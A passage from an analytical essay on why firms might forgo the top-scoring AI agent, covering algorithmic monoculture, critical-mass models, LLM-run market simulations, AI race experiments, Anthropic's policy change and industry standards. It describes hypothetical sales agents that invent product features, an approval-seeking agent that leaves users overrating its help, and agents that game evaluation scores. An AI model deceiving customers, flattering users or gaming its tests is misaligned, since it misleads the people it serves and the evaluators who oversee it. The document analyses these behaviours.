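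A firm can also gain by choosing a different agent from its rival's when two copies of the same agent would make the same mistakes. Researchers call widespread reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

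In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a ranking system available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the shared system, the second firm to hire gets the system's second choice. If that firm had used its own, equally accurate evaluator, it would often have had a different first choice, who would probably be better than the shared system's second choice.

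Suppose there are three candidates, only one of whom is any good. Each firm's own evaluator has a 2/3 chance of ranking the good candidate first, and a 1/6 chance each of ranking them second or third. The shared system makes the same kinds of mistake but may be more accurate. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, averaged over who hires first.

| How often the shared system is right | Both use own evaluators | Both use shared system | One uses each: own evaluator | One uses each: shared system |
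|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 45.8% | 41.7% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 44.6% | 47.9% |
| 76% | 45.8% | 44.0% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| 90% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 37.1% | 60.4% |

If the shared system is right 70 per cent of the time and the rival is using it, the firm does better with its own less accurate evaluator (44.6 per cent) than with the shared system (42.5 per cent). Restraint is the better choice in this case even for a firm that cares only about winning, although the rival still does better than the firm, at 47.9 per cent.

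When the shared system is right 76 per cent of the time, each firm prefers to use it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. A firm that gives it up alone drops from 44.0 to 42.3 per cent, so its restraint won't survive unless its rival is restrained too. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the shared system but end up worse off for using it. In the example, this happens between 73 and 83 per cent. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the system.

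Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing selfishly still get, together, at least half the value they could have achieved. This holds for any number of firms and ranking systems, as long as each system is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Losing half would still be a large loss, but the typical loss may be much smaller. In the example at 76 per cent, the chance that either firm hires the good candidate falls only from 92 to 88 per cent.

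Sharing a system also does less harm if the system combines many independent judgements. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) compares firms that use separate estimates with firms that all use the average of those estimates. The shared average can be more accurate, because every decision then uses all the firms' information. Two firms that use the same AI agent get this benefit only if the agent draws on a wide range of evidence.

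Some markets reward difference more directly. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) illustrates this with the word game Scattergories, in which an answer scores only if it is valid and nobody else gives it. If a chatbot almost always answers "Salmon" when asked for a fish beginning with S, two players who use it will usually score nothing. A player would do better with a chatbot that makes more mistakes but gives different answers.

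Raghavan proved that one tool can outperform another when there is no competition, yet attract fewer users once many people compete. In experiments with six small language models, the best model also depended on how much competition there was. Competition led players to give more varied answers, but not as varied as would have been best for them as a group.

The accounting firm's sales agent could face either problem. If both firms' copies of Agent 7 identify the same businesses as promising, the firms will chase the same prospects and miss the same opportunities. If the copies write similar advertisements, neither firm will stand out. Variety is much less valuable in the tax calculations, where customers just want the right answer.

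Random selection helps avoid duplication, because an agent drawn from the best five will usually differ from the rival's top performer. But the two agents may run on the same language model and share many of its errors, so the firm would have to check whether the agents' choices differ in practice.

### Fewer failures and more trust

A restrained firm might also benefit from avoiding expensive failures. No study seems to have compared the failure rates of firms that choose AI agents cautiously with those of firms that take the top scorer, so the size of this benefit is a guess. The benefit also depends on what causes the failures. If one of the twenty agents is dangerous but this doesn't affect its score, the top scorer and an agent drawn at random from the best five each have a one-in-twenty chance of being the dangerous one. The random draw is safer only if dangerous behaviour tends to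 raise the score.

The benefit could be larger when all the firm's rivals use the same agent and it fails them all at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who describe how similar methods of credit assessment failed together when economic conditions changed. A lender that had used a different method might have been in a strong position afterwards.

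In the earlier market of ten firms, the restrained firm has 6.2 per cent of sales instead of an even 10. If the other nine all had to withdraw their agent and the restrained firm could take over all their customers, about 15 days of this a year would make up for its lost share. If it could take over only a tenth of those customers, it would need almost five months. Avoiding failures can therefore make up for the sales a firm loses through restraint, but a small firm with little spare capacity shouldn't count on it.

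Restraint might also win the trust of customers, suppliers and other counterparties. The best direct evidence on how people treat a firm known to use a cooperative agent is discouraging. In a study by Normann and colleagues, only 27 per cent of the sellers who faced the cooperative algorithm without using it themselves cooperated with it consistently, even though cooperation would have earned them more. But these sellers were competitors, and customers have no similar reason to want the firm to do badly.

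Customers can reward careful selection only if they know about it. In *Project Deal*, people often failed to notice whether a strong or a weak model had represented them, and a customer is even less likely to know why a firm chose one sales agent over another. The accounting firm would need to offer something customers can check, such as a refund if the software lacks a feature the agent promised. Refunds would cost a firm using Agent 12 very little, while a rival using Agent 7 would have to pay one each time its agent sold a tax module that didn't exist.

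## How restraint spreads or collapses among many principals

A firm with one rival only has to predict what that rival will do, but when it has nine, the value of its restraint also depends on how many of them practise it. Each firm's choice therefore changes the value of restraint for the others.

### Ten firms and a critical mass

Suppose ten firms sell accounting software, and each earns 100 a year if all of them are restrained. A firm that switches to the top-performing agent takes business worth 8/9 from each restrained rival, or 8 in total if all nine are restrained. The agent's conduct also hurts the trade's reputation, which costs every firm 1, including the one that switched.

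The first firm to switch therefore gains 7, and so does the last. The last firm has no restrained rivals left to take business from, but by switching it stops losing 8/9 to each of the nine others. Since switching is worth 7 whatever the others do, all ten firms switch. They then take no business from one another, and each suffers ten doses of harm and earns 90.

Suppose restrained firms can gain by dealing only with one another, perhaps by referring customers or sharing the cost of inspecting agents. A restrained firm gains 12 if all nine others are restrained, and proportionally less if fewer are. With five restrained partners it gains 6.7, less than the 7 from switching, but with six it gains 8. The *critical mass* is the number of restrained principals above which restraint pays for each of them. Here it is six, because each firm needs six partners, which takes a group of seven.

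| Other firms that are restrained | Earnings if restrained | Earnings if switched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 102.3 | 101.3 |
| 9 | 112.0 | 107.0 |

There are now two stable outcomes. If everyone is restrained, each firm earns 112 and would lose 5 by switching. If nobody is, each earns 90 and would lose 7 by showing restraint alone. Every firm prefers the first outcome, but none can reach it by itself.

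The critical mass depends on the size of the benefits. If restrained firms could gain at most 8 from one another, each would need eight partners. If contest sensitivity were higher and a switching firm could take up to 14, its net gain would be 13, and a firm would do better by switching even if all the others were restrained.

In this example, restraint also collapses more easily than it spreads. If four of ten restrained firms abandon restraint, the remaining six have only five partners each and want to abandon it too. If no firms are restrained, six have to adopt restraint at about the same time before a seventh wants to join them. If each firm has a 1 per cent chance of changing its policy by accident each year, four firms accidentally abandoning restraint in the same year is about 10,000 times as likely as six accidentally adopting it. These odds would reverse if the maximum benefit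 were 20 instead of 12, because a firm would need only four partners to prefer restraint.

Firms differ in how many others must show restraint before they will, and small differences can greatly affect how far restraint spreads. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One would riot alone, another would join one rioter, another would join two, and so on, so the whole crowd ends up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the riot stops at one person. Likewise, a single firm with its own reasons for restraint could lead its entire industry to follow or be left alone, and a survey of the average firm's attitude wouldn't be enough to predict which.

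### Adoption by word of mouth

A cautious agent can also reach a critical level of adoption because its users learn from one another. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) analyses a community whose members each choose between two AI agents, described as genies who grant wishes. One seeks approval and leaves its users thinking it helped them more than it did. The other checks each request for harm to the user and the community, and may modify or refuse it. People who haven't used the second agent tend to underrate it, but members compare experiences and tend to copy whoever seems better off.

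As more people use the harm-minimising agent, more of the others pay attention to what the community has learned about both agents. In one of Lewis-Sandy's settings, users overrate the approval-seeking agent by 1 unit and underrate the harm-minimising one by 0.3. The harm-minimising agent is worth 0.1 less to its own user, but people value the harm it spares others at 1, so it starts 0.4 behind. If everybody pays attention, the underrating disappears and the overrating falls by 0.8, which puts the harm-minimising agent 0.7 ahead. If attention to both agents grows at the same rate, they are rated equally when 36 per cent of people are paying attention.

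Lewis-Sandy proved that, under certain conditions, there is a critical share of users below which the community drifts back to the approval-seeking agent. Above that share, the harm-minimising agent very probably takes over completely. The example depends heavily on people caring about harm to others. If they did not care at all, the harm-minimising agent would be 0.3 behind even if everybody paid attention, and it would never win.

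The size of the community matters too. If the critical share is 40 per cent, the proof requires more than ten members who judge independently. But the expected time to move everyone from one agent to the other grows exponentially with the number of independent members. In the model, every request uses up a limited resource, such as money or patience, so a large community may exhaust it before changing agents.

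The same process can lock in a bad standard. In Lewis-Sandy's example, the villagers tell the harm-minimising genie that they value honesty above all else. It then honestly grants greedy wishes that harm other villagers much later. The people who make these wishes are satisfied, so others copy them. Once everyone uses this genie, nobody has another one to compare it with, and nothing in the model corrects the mistake. This lock-in requires the misaligned agent to be much more useful to its own user than the alternative, by about 0.8 units on the scale above. Without that advantage, the misaligned agent is not adopted in the first place.

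The ten accounting firms could have the same problem. Suppose they agree to use only agents that pass a test for whether they invent product features, but the test ignores whether an agent sells customers subscriptions they don't need. The firms still gain up to 12 from dealing with one another, so they have as much reason to stay in the agreement as they would if the test were well chosen.

### Refusing to deal with unrestrained firms

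In the ten-firm example, restraint survives because restrained firms favour one another. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested a stricter version of this idea in a simulated economy of 100 farms run by AI agents. Half grew barley and half grew hops, and a farm had to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm decided how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, new farms replaced 40 of the existing ones and copied the rules of farms that had invested heavily, which put generous farms at a disadvantage.

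Each farm had a short written constitution, which its trading partner could read. The agents revised these constitutions after each round, and each farm also had a 25 per cent chance of having one of its rules rewritten from scratch. Chassang ran each of four versions of the economy ten times, with 100 rounds per run. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
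|---|---|---|---|
| Send at least half to humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax these rules when sharing is rare | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Simple generosity eroded quickly. Sharing lasted longer under the strictest rule, which required partners to be selective too, but then it fell steeply. That rule also delivered hardly any more beer to humans than the simpler refusal rule, because farms turned down so many productive trades. Under each of the first three constitutions, the share sent to humans had fallen to about 6 per cent by the last 20 rounds.

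Chassang's model explains the steep collapse. Suppose strict farms make up a share *p* of the population, send half their beer to humans, and trade only with one another. A strict farm finds a partner with probability *p* and invests half its output, so its growth is proportional to *p*/2. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms but invests everything, so its growth is proportional to 1 − *p*. Strict farms therefore grow faster only if they are more than two-thirds of the population. Below that level, their share shrinks rapidly because they refuse many trades and still give away half of what they make.

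If changes of type are rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of ten farms will, in the long run, be entirely strict about 0.2 per cent of the time and entirely selfish for almost all the rest. As with the ten firms, it takes fewer accidents to break the strict majority than to rebuild it.

Farms that enforce the rule only when they are a large majority avoid this weakness. In the mathematical model, they behave selfishly while they are few, so they lose nothing to selfish farms. They start sharing once they pass the critical mass. Under suitable conditions, a population that can include such farms will, in the long run, consist entirely of them at least half the time.

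In the simulation, the agents couldn't observe how many farms shared their rules, so they looked at the average share of beer that went to humans in the previous round. If it was above 40 per cent, they applied every trading restriction. If it was below, they accepted any partner who sent something to humans. They also sent less to humans themselves when their partner wasn't committed to sharing. Humans got about a quarter more beer than under the strictest rule, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Sharing still declined over time, but it stayed higher throughout than under the other enforcement rules.

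Chassang made farms die and rules change quickly to reduce computation, so the simulation isn't a guide to how fast restraint would disappear in a real industry. Real firms also can't read one another's rules for choosing agents. A firm could claim to choose by process, secretly deploy the top performer, and get both the gains from switching and the benefits of belonging to the restrained group.

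The accounting firm could still use the idea by announcing that it will give up the top performer for as long as six others do the same. If too few join, it earns 90 like everyone else, instead of the 83 it would earn if it alone gave up the top performer. But if all ten firms wait for six others to go first, none starts, so they would need to agree on a date to start together.

### How many steady firms a market needs

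*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) varied the number of restrained firms. Five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same product for a simulated year. Each customer saw the prices of a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. Firms sometimes cut prices below what they paid for the goods, and a firm closed permanently when it ran out of cash. The researchers told some firms to be "stabilising", which meant never selling below cost and not following rivals' price cuts.

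Karten and colleagues report that when customers compared three firms and all the sellers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 87 per cent of firms went bankrupt with no stabilising firms. The rate stayed above 80 per cent with one or three stabilising firms and fell to 7 per cent with five. Each rate comes from only three runs of five firms, so 7 per cent means one bankrupt firm out of fifteen.

In the same market, no firms went bankrupt when they all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 without stabilising instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the bankruptcy rate was 67 per cent without those instructions and more than 80 per cent with three stabilising firms. The number of restrained firms a market needs can therefore depend heavily on which model they all use.

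Whether restrained firms can form a critical mass also depends on contest sensitivity, because no number of them is enough if competing with each other bankrupts most of them. When each customer saw only one firm, three stabilising firms kept bankruptcies to between 13 and 20 per cent with all three models. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65 per cent went bankrupt even if every firm was stabilising, probably because the cheapest firm then gets every customer, however small its price advantage. Each firm started with $500 and paid $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5 per cent of its cash, so a firm that sold nothing would last only about 51 days.

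Fewer restrained agents may be needed if each one performs better. Karten and colleagues trained a small model to keep its market stable. The number of firms playing this stabilising role varied from one to all five, depending on how well training was going. Their restraint helped the other firms, whose survival rate rose from zero to 68 per cent during training, but the stabilising firms still did better, reaching survival rates between 84 and 99 per cent.

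These firms showed restraint only in pricing, so customers may pay more, as they do with softer pricing agents. In the stable markets, prices were about 1.5 to 2.7 times cost, though some of that margin covers overheads.

### Races to develop AI

Researchers studied an older version of this problem in competition between AI developers. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 article by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The danger tends to increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, when taking risks matters more than skill, and when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

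Those teams choose only once. From 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues studied races in evolving populations of developers, who copy strategies that earn more. They examined how incentives, regulation and differences between developers affect the spread of unsafe behaviour.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired up 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The leader won 100 points but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which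 the leader had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The experiment supported neither of the researchers' predictions. People chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The rules of the game may explain the first result. In a nine-round race against somebody who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win, and it carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. A player who does this earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if both players always choose Safe.

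Later analysis found that participants tended to copy their rival. For a participant who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, participants who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each person's first choice. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations were found after the fact and may not be causal.

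They also built an evolutionary model of the game with four strategies. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Even at the highest risk, conditional restraint did best, as in Chassang's simulation.

The experiment had only two players in each race, so it can't show whether restraint gets harder with more rivals. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the race in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall consistently with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how firms would behave.

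Selfish firms will sometimes restrain themselves without any special benefits for doing so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper compares racing with pacing, which means slowing down to let safety research catch up. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and either can be when the risk is in between.

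For example, suppose two firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If the firms slow down to match it, their profits grow by only 5 per cent, so racing earns them more unless it carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5 per cent a year. Choosing a sales agent rarely involves a shared danger on that scale. In the ten-firm example, the harm from each switch would have to rise from 1 to more than 8 before self-interest alone stopped firms from switching.

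Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. The 2016 result that information increases danger seems to conflict with this, probably because the teams in that model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can respond when they see a rival accelerate, which gives the rival less reason to accelerate. Accounting firms are closer to this second case because they can change agents at any time, so their restraint would probably last longer if each could see which agents the others were using.

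### Anthropic's pause commitment

In at least one prominent case, a company withdrew a promise of restraint because its rivals hadn't made the same one, though the promise was about developing AI models, not choosing agents. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safety measures its models would need as they became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place in time.

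Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer carry out safety research.

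This is the competitive objection in the company's own words, but Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen. It was acting on a prediction that it would lose ground. The same can happen in the ten-firm example, where a firm that expects fewer than six others to stay restrained does best to abandon restraint immediately.

Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. It also cited a political climate opposed to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It had introduced an earlier set of safeguards by itself at a reasonable cost, and it promised to keep those or stronger ones.

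Press coverage treated the change as a retreat. Firstpost described it as weakening one of Anthropic's cornerstone safety pledges, and reported that the company had blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. PC Gamer emphasised that the core commitment to pause was gone. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A critic could reply that competitors were the reason for making a binding promise, since a company hardly needs one if keeping it would not put it at a disadvantage.

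The original policy had some influence on rivals. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that these voluntary standards helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. But rivals copied the practice of publishing a safety framework much more than any willingness to stop.

Anthropic's new policy also kept a conditional form of restraint, committing the company to follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still has an appendix for commitments related to competitors. This conditional approach resembles Chassang's majority-only enforcement and has the same weakness if every developer waits for the rest. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026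 for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

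## Industry standards

If ten firms are each waiting for the others to go first, they could all agree to follow an industry standard. The standard could set a minimum that every deployed agent must meet, or it could prescribe how firms choose among the agents that meet it. A minimum is much easier to check, but it solves only part of the problem because each firm still decides how to choose among the agents that qualify.

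### A minimum or a method

In the earlier example, when only one firm rejected the ten bluffing sales agents, it fell about 1.05 standard deviations behind a rival that took the top performer. If every firm obeys a standard that bans bluffing agents, that gap disappears.

Firms will still compete over the ten agents that remain. The best of the ten has an expected score of 1.54, and the best five average 0.74. A firm that worries about luck, or about misconduct the standard doesn't mention, might draw at random from those five. Its expected score would then be 0.80 lower than that of a rival that takes the top scorer, a larger gap than the 0.65 when there were twenty agents. A minimum therefore protects a firm's restraint only for the conduct it covers.

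A standard could instead require every member to draw at random from the best five agents that pass. No firm would then fall behind on average, but two firms' agents would differ by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, and a firm that drew the fifth-best agent would have a good reason to cheat. Drawing again every quarter would even out the luck but bring back the weakness that Taylor identified, since each draw is another chance to deploy a dangerous agent.

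### How to prove that a draw was random

An inspector can check whether an agent meets a minimum standard by posing as a customer. If Agent 7 mentions the phantom tax module in one conversation out of ten, the inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching it in 30 test conversations.

A random draw is harder to check, because an honest firm will get the top performer one time in five. Industry-wide results don't help much if there are few firms. Among ten honest firms, four or more will draw the top performer about 12 per cent of the time. A dishonest firm can also repeat the draw in secret and report only the result it likes. With ten attempts, it has an 89 per cent chance of getting the top performer at least once.

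The firm can rule out secret attempts by committing to its shortlist before anyone knows the random number. An auditor would need four records:

1. A dated log of every test the firm ran, including tests of agents it later dropped.
2. A numbered shortlist, which the firm gives to the auditor before the draw.
3. A random number that an outside body publishes afterwards, and a rule fixed in advance for turning it into a choice. For example, the firm could divide the number by five and use the remainder to pick the agent.
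4. Deployment logs showing that the chosen agent is the one that serves customers, with the same instructions it had in the trial.

Even with these records, a firm could fill its shortlist with the top performer and four slightly different versions of it, so the standard would have to define what counts as a separate agent. The fourth record matters because, as Liang and Xu's negotiations suggested, an agent's set-up can affect its results more than the underlying model does. Without that record, a firm could draw a mild agent and then instruct it to behave like the one it passed over.

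The other forms of restraint need different evidence. A firm that claims to have accepted the first agent above a threshold could have tested all twenty and presented the best as the first. To show that it didn't, it would have to fix the testing order in advance and send the auditor each score as it came in. A firm that claims to choose by process could give the auditor its inspectors' ratings before it sees any sales figures.

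All of this requires access to the firm's internal records, and the firm may be paying the auditor. Who checks compliance therefore matters much more for a standard that prescribes a method than for one that sets a minimum.

### What makes members comply

The ten-firm example shows how strong the temptation to cheat can be. When all ten firms are restrained and favour one another, each earns 112 a year. A firm that secretly deploys the top performer gains 7 from the switch and keeps the benefits of membership, so it earns 119. It earns 107 if the others find out and expel it.

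Each year of undetected cheating therefore gains the firm 7, and each year after expulsion costs it 5. Over ten years, cheating pays if the firm avoids detection for a little more than four of them. If the association fines cheats instead of expelling them, and its audits catch a cheat in one year out of four, the fine must exceed 28 to deter cheating. Few trade associations would be willing to charge that much, since it is a quarter of an honest member's annual earnings.

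Publishing the result can add to the penalty if customers care about it. Large customers can also refuse to buy from firms without a certificate, and insurers can charge those firms more or decline to cover them. Customers and insurers have the advantage that they don't compete with the firms they punish.

A weakly enforced standard can harm a restrained firm. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how membership can become a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike. A firm using Agent 7 has more to hide than a firm using Agent 12, so it would gain more from a label that certifies honesty.

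### Responsible Care and INPO

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a scheme with almost no enforcement. The American chemical industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

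King and Lenox compared toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members when the scheme began. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, although that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have seemed to improve more slowly because they reported their emissions more carefully from the start. But none of the tests found that membership helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members did not. King and Lenox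 suggest that the scheme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that stayed out of it.

The nuclear industry built a much stricter scheme. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant. The reports are confidential, but every year the chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them. A plant's grade also affects what it pays the industry's collective insurer.

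INPO did not have this authority at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A review by senior executives then gave it more power.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, judges it a surprising success. The evidence is weaker in one respect than for Responsible Care, because every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO and there are no non-members to compare. The government also regulated the same plants throughout. Lochbaum (2008) points out that INPO's standards are higher than the government's, so a plant must fall below INPO's standards before it falls below the government's. If INPO's enforcement always worked, it would correct a failing plant before the government had to act. INPO did not correct the problems in time at Davis-Besse in Ohio, D. C. Cook in Michigan or Palo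 Verde in Arizona.

INPO was still much better placed to change its members' behaviour, because it sent inspectors instead of relying on self-assessment, and poor grades cost money. It also had a government regulator behind it. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from outsiders who are well informed about the members. Responsible Care later moved in this direction. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative told the *Duke Chronicle* that it had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

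Two of INPO's advantages would be hard to copy. The utilities knew that another accident anywhere could threaten all of them, whereas an accounting firm may gain customers when a rival's sales agent is dishonest. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a company that took a plant offline for repairs had less reason to fear losing its customers for good. Newcomers may be less willing to accept such a scheme. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, several nuclear startups have balked at joining INPO.

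Accounting firms could copy the utilities' inspections and insurance terms. But because the firms compete for the same customers, they would gain more from cheating than the utilities did, so they would need stronger penalties to prevent it.

### Standards for AI agents in late 2026

None of the main standards and agreements for AI tells a deployer how to choose among acceptable agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drawing up voluntary guidelines, supporting shared protocols that let agents work together, and researching how to verify an agent's identity (*AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Its security evaluations, intended partly for "consumer comparison", bear most directly on the choice of an agent. These could help a firm reject insecure agents, but they would also give buyers another score to rank agents by. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects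 NIST's work to influence procurement requirements and financial supervision, which could give the guidelines more force.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires policies, risk assessments and oversight of suppliers, and outside auditors can certify compliance. It does not prescribe a selection rule, so a firm that always takes the top-scoring agent and a firm that draws at random could both qualify. But a restrained firm could write its random draw into its certified procedures and ask the auditor to check that it follows them. This may be the easiest way for a single firm to prove its restraint using an existing standard.

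Some certification schemes are linked to insurance. The best known is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. It combines requirements for AI agents with independent testing, and certification can help a company get insurance. This resembles INPO's link between grades and insurance costs, but the certificate applies to the agent and sets only a minimum standard, so a buyer can still choose the top performer among certified agents.

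Developers have also made broader promises. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. They agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and report the results to a board committee. The outside auditor makes the accord stronger than the original Responsible Care, but compliance is voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump described the accord as "morally binding".

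In November, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call, promising common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body of their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. That organisation can fine and expel its members, and a government agency supervises it. But according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies plan to launch theirs by early 2027 at the latest, without government oversight. King and Lenox thought such oversight was the feature most important to INPO's success.

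### When restraint becomes a restraint of trade

A standard that made every firm give up its best agent might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts treat price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output as illegal *per se*, regardless of their effects. They judge most other collaborations under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

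A safety standard specifies what a product must or must not do, and leaves firms free to compete on everything else. An output agreement limits how much firms produce or, more broadly, how good their products are or how soon they release them. If the ten accounting firms agree to reject agents that invent product features, customers get more accurate information and the firms can still compete to have the best honest agent. But if they agree never to deploy the top performer, no customer can get a better agent by switching firms. A rule that every firm must draw its agent from the best five is closer to the second agreement, even though its purpose may be safety.

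The firms could argue that the draw gives customers a better product. In an earlier example, drawing from the top five scorers had a higher expected true value than taking the top scorer if the chance of a gaming agent was above about 16 per cent. The firms would need evidence that gaming was at least that likely, and that true value to the firm was also value to its customers.

Arguing that competition itself is dangerous would be a weaker defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

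A standard on pricing agents would be even riskier. In the *Agent Bazaar* simulation, firms were more likely to survive when enough of them refused to follow rivals' price cuts. If real competitors agreed to use only agents that behaved this way, they would be agreeing on how to set prices.

Lawyers have already used these arguments against AI developers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Six days earlier, Dario Amodei's essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown had won public support from rival leaders. The subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to any company slowing down on its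 own.

A company that asks its rivals to join it in holding back therefore risks a lawsuit. Public statements of support are not necessarily an agreement, though, and the plaintiffs still have to prove one existed.

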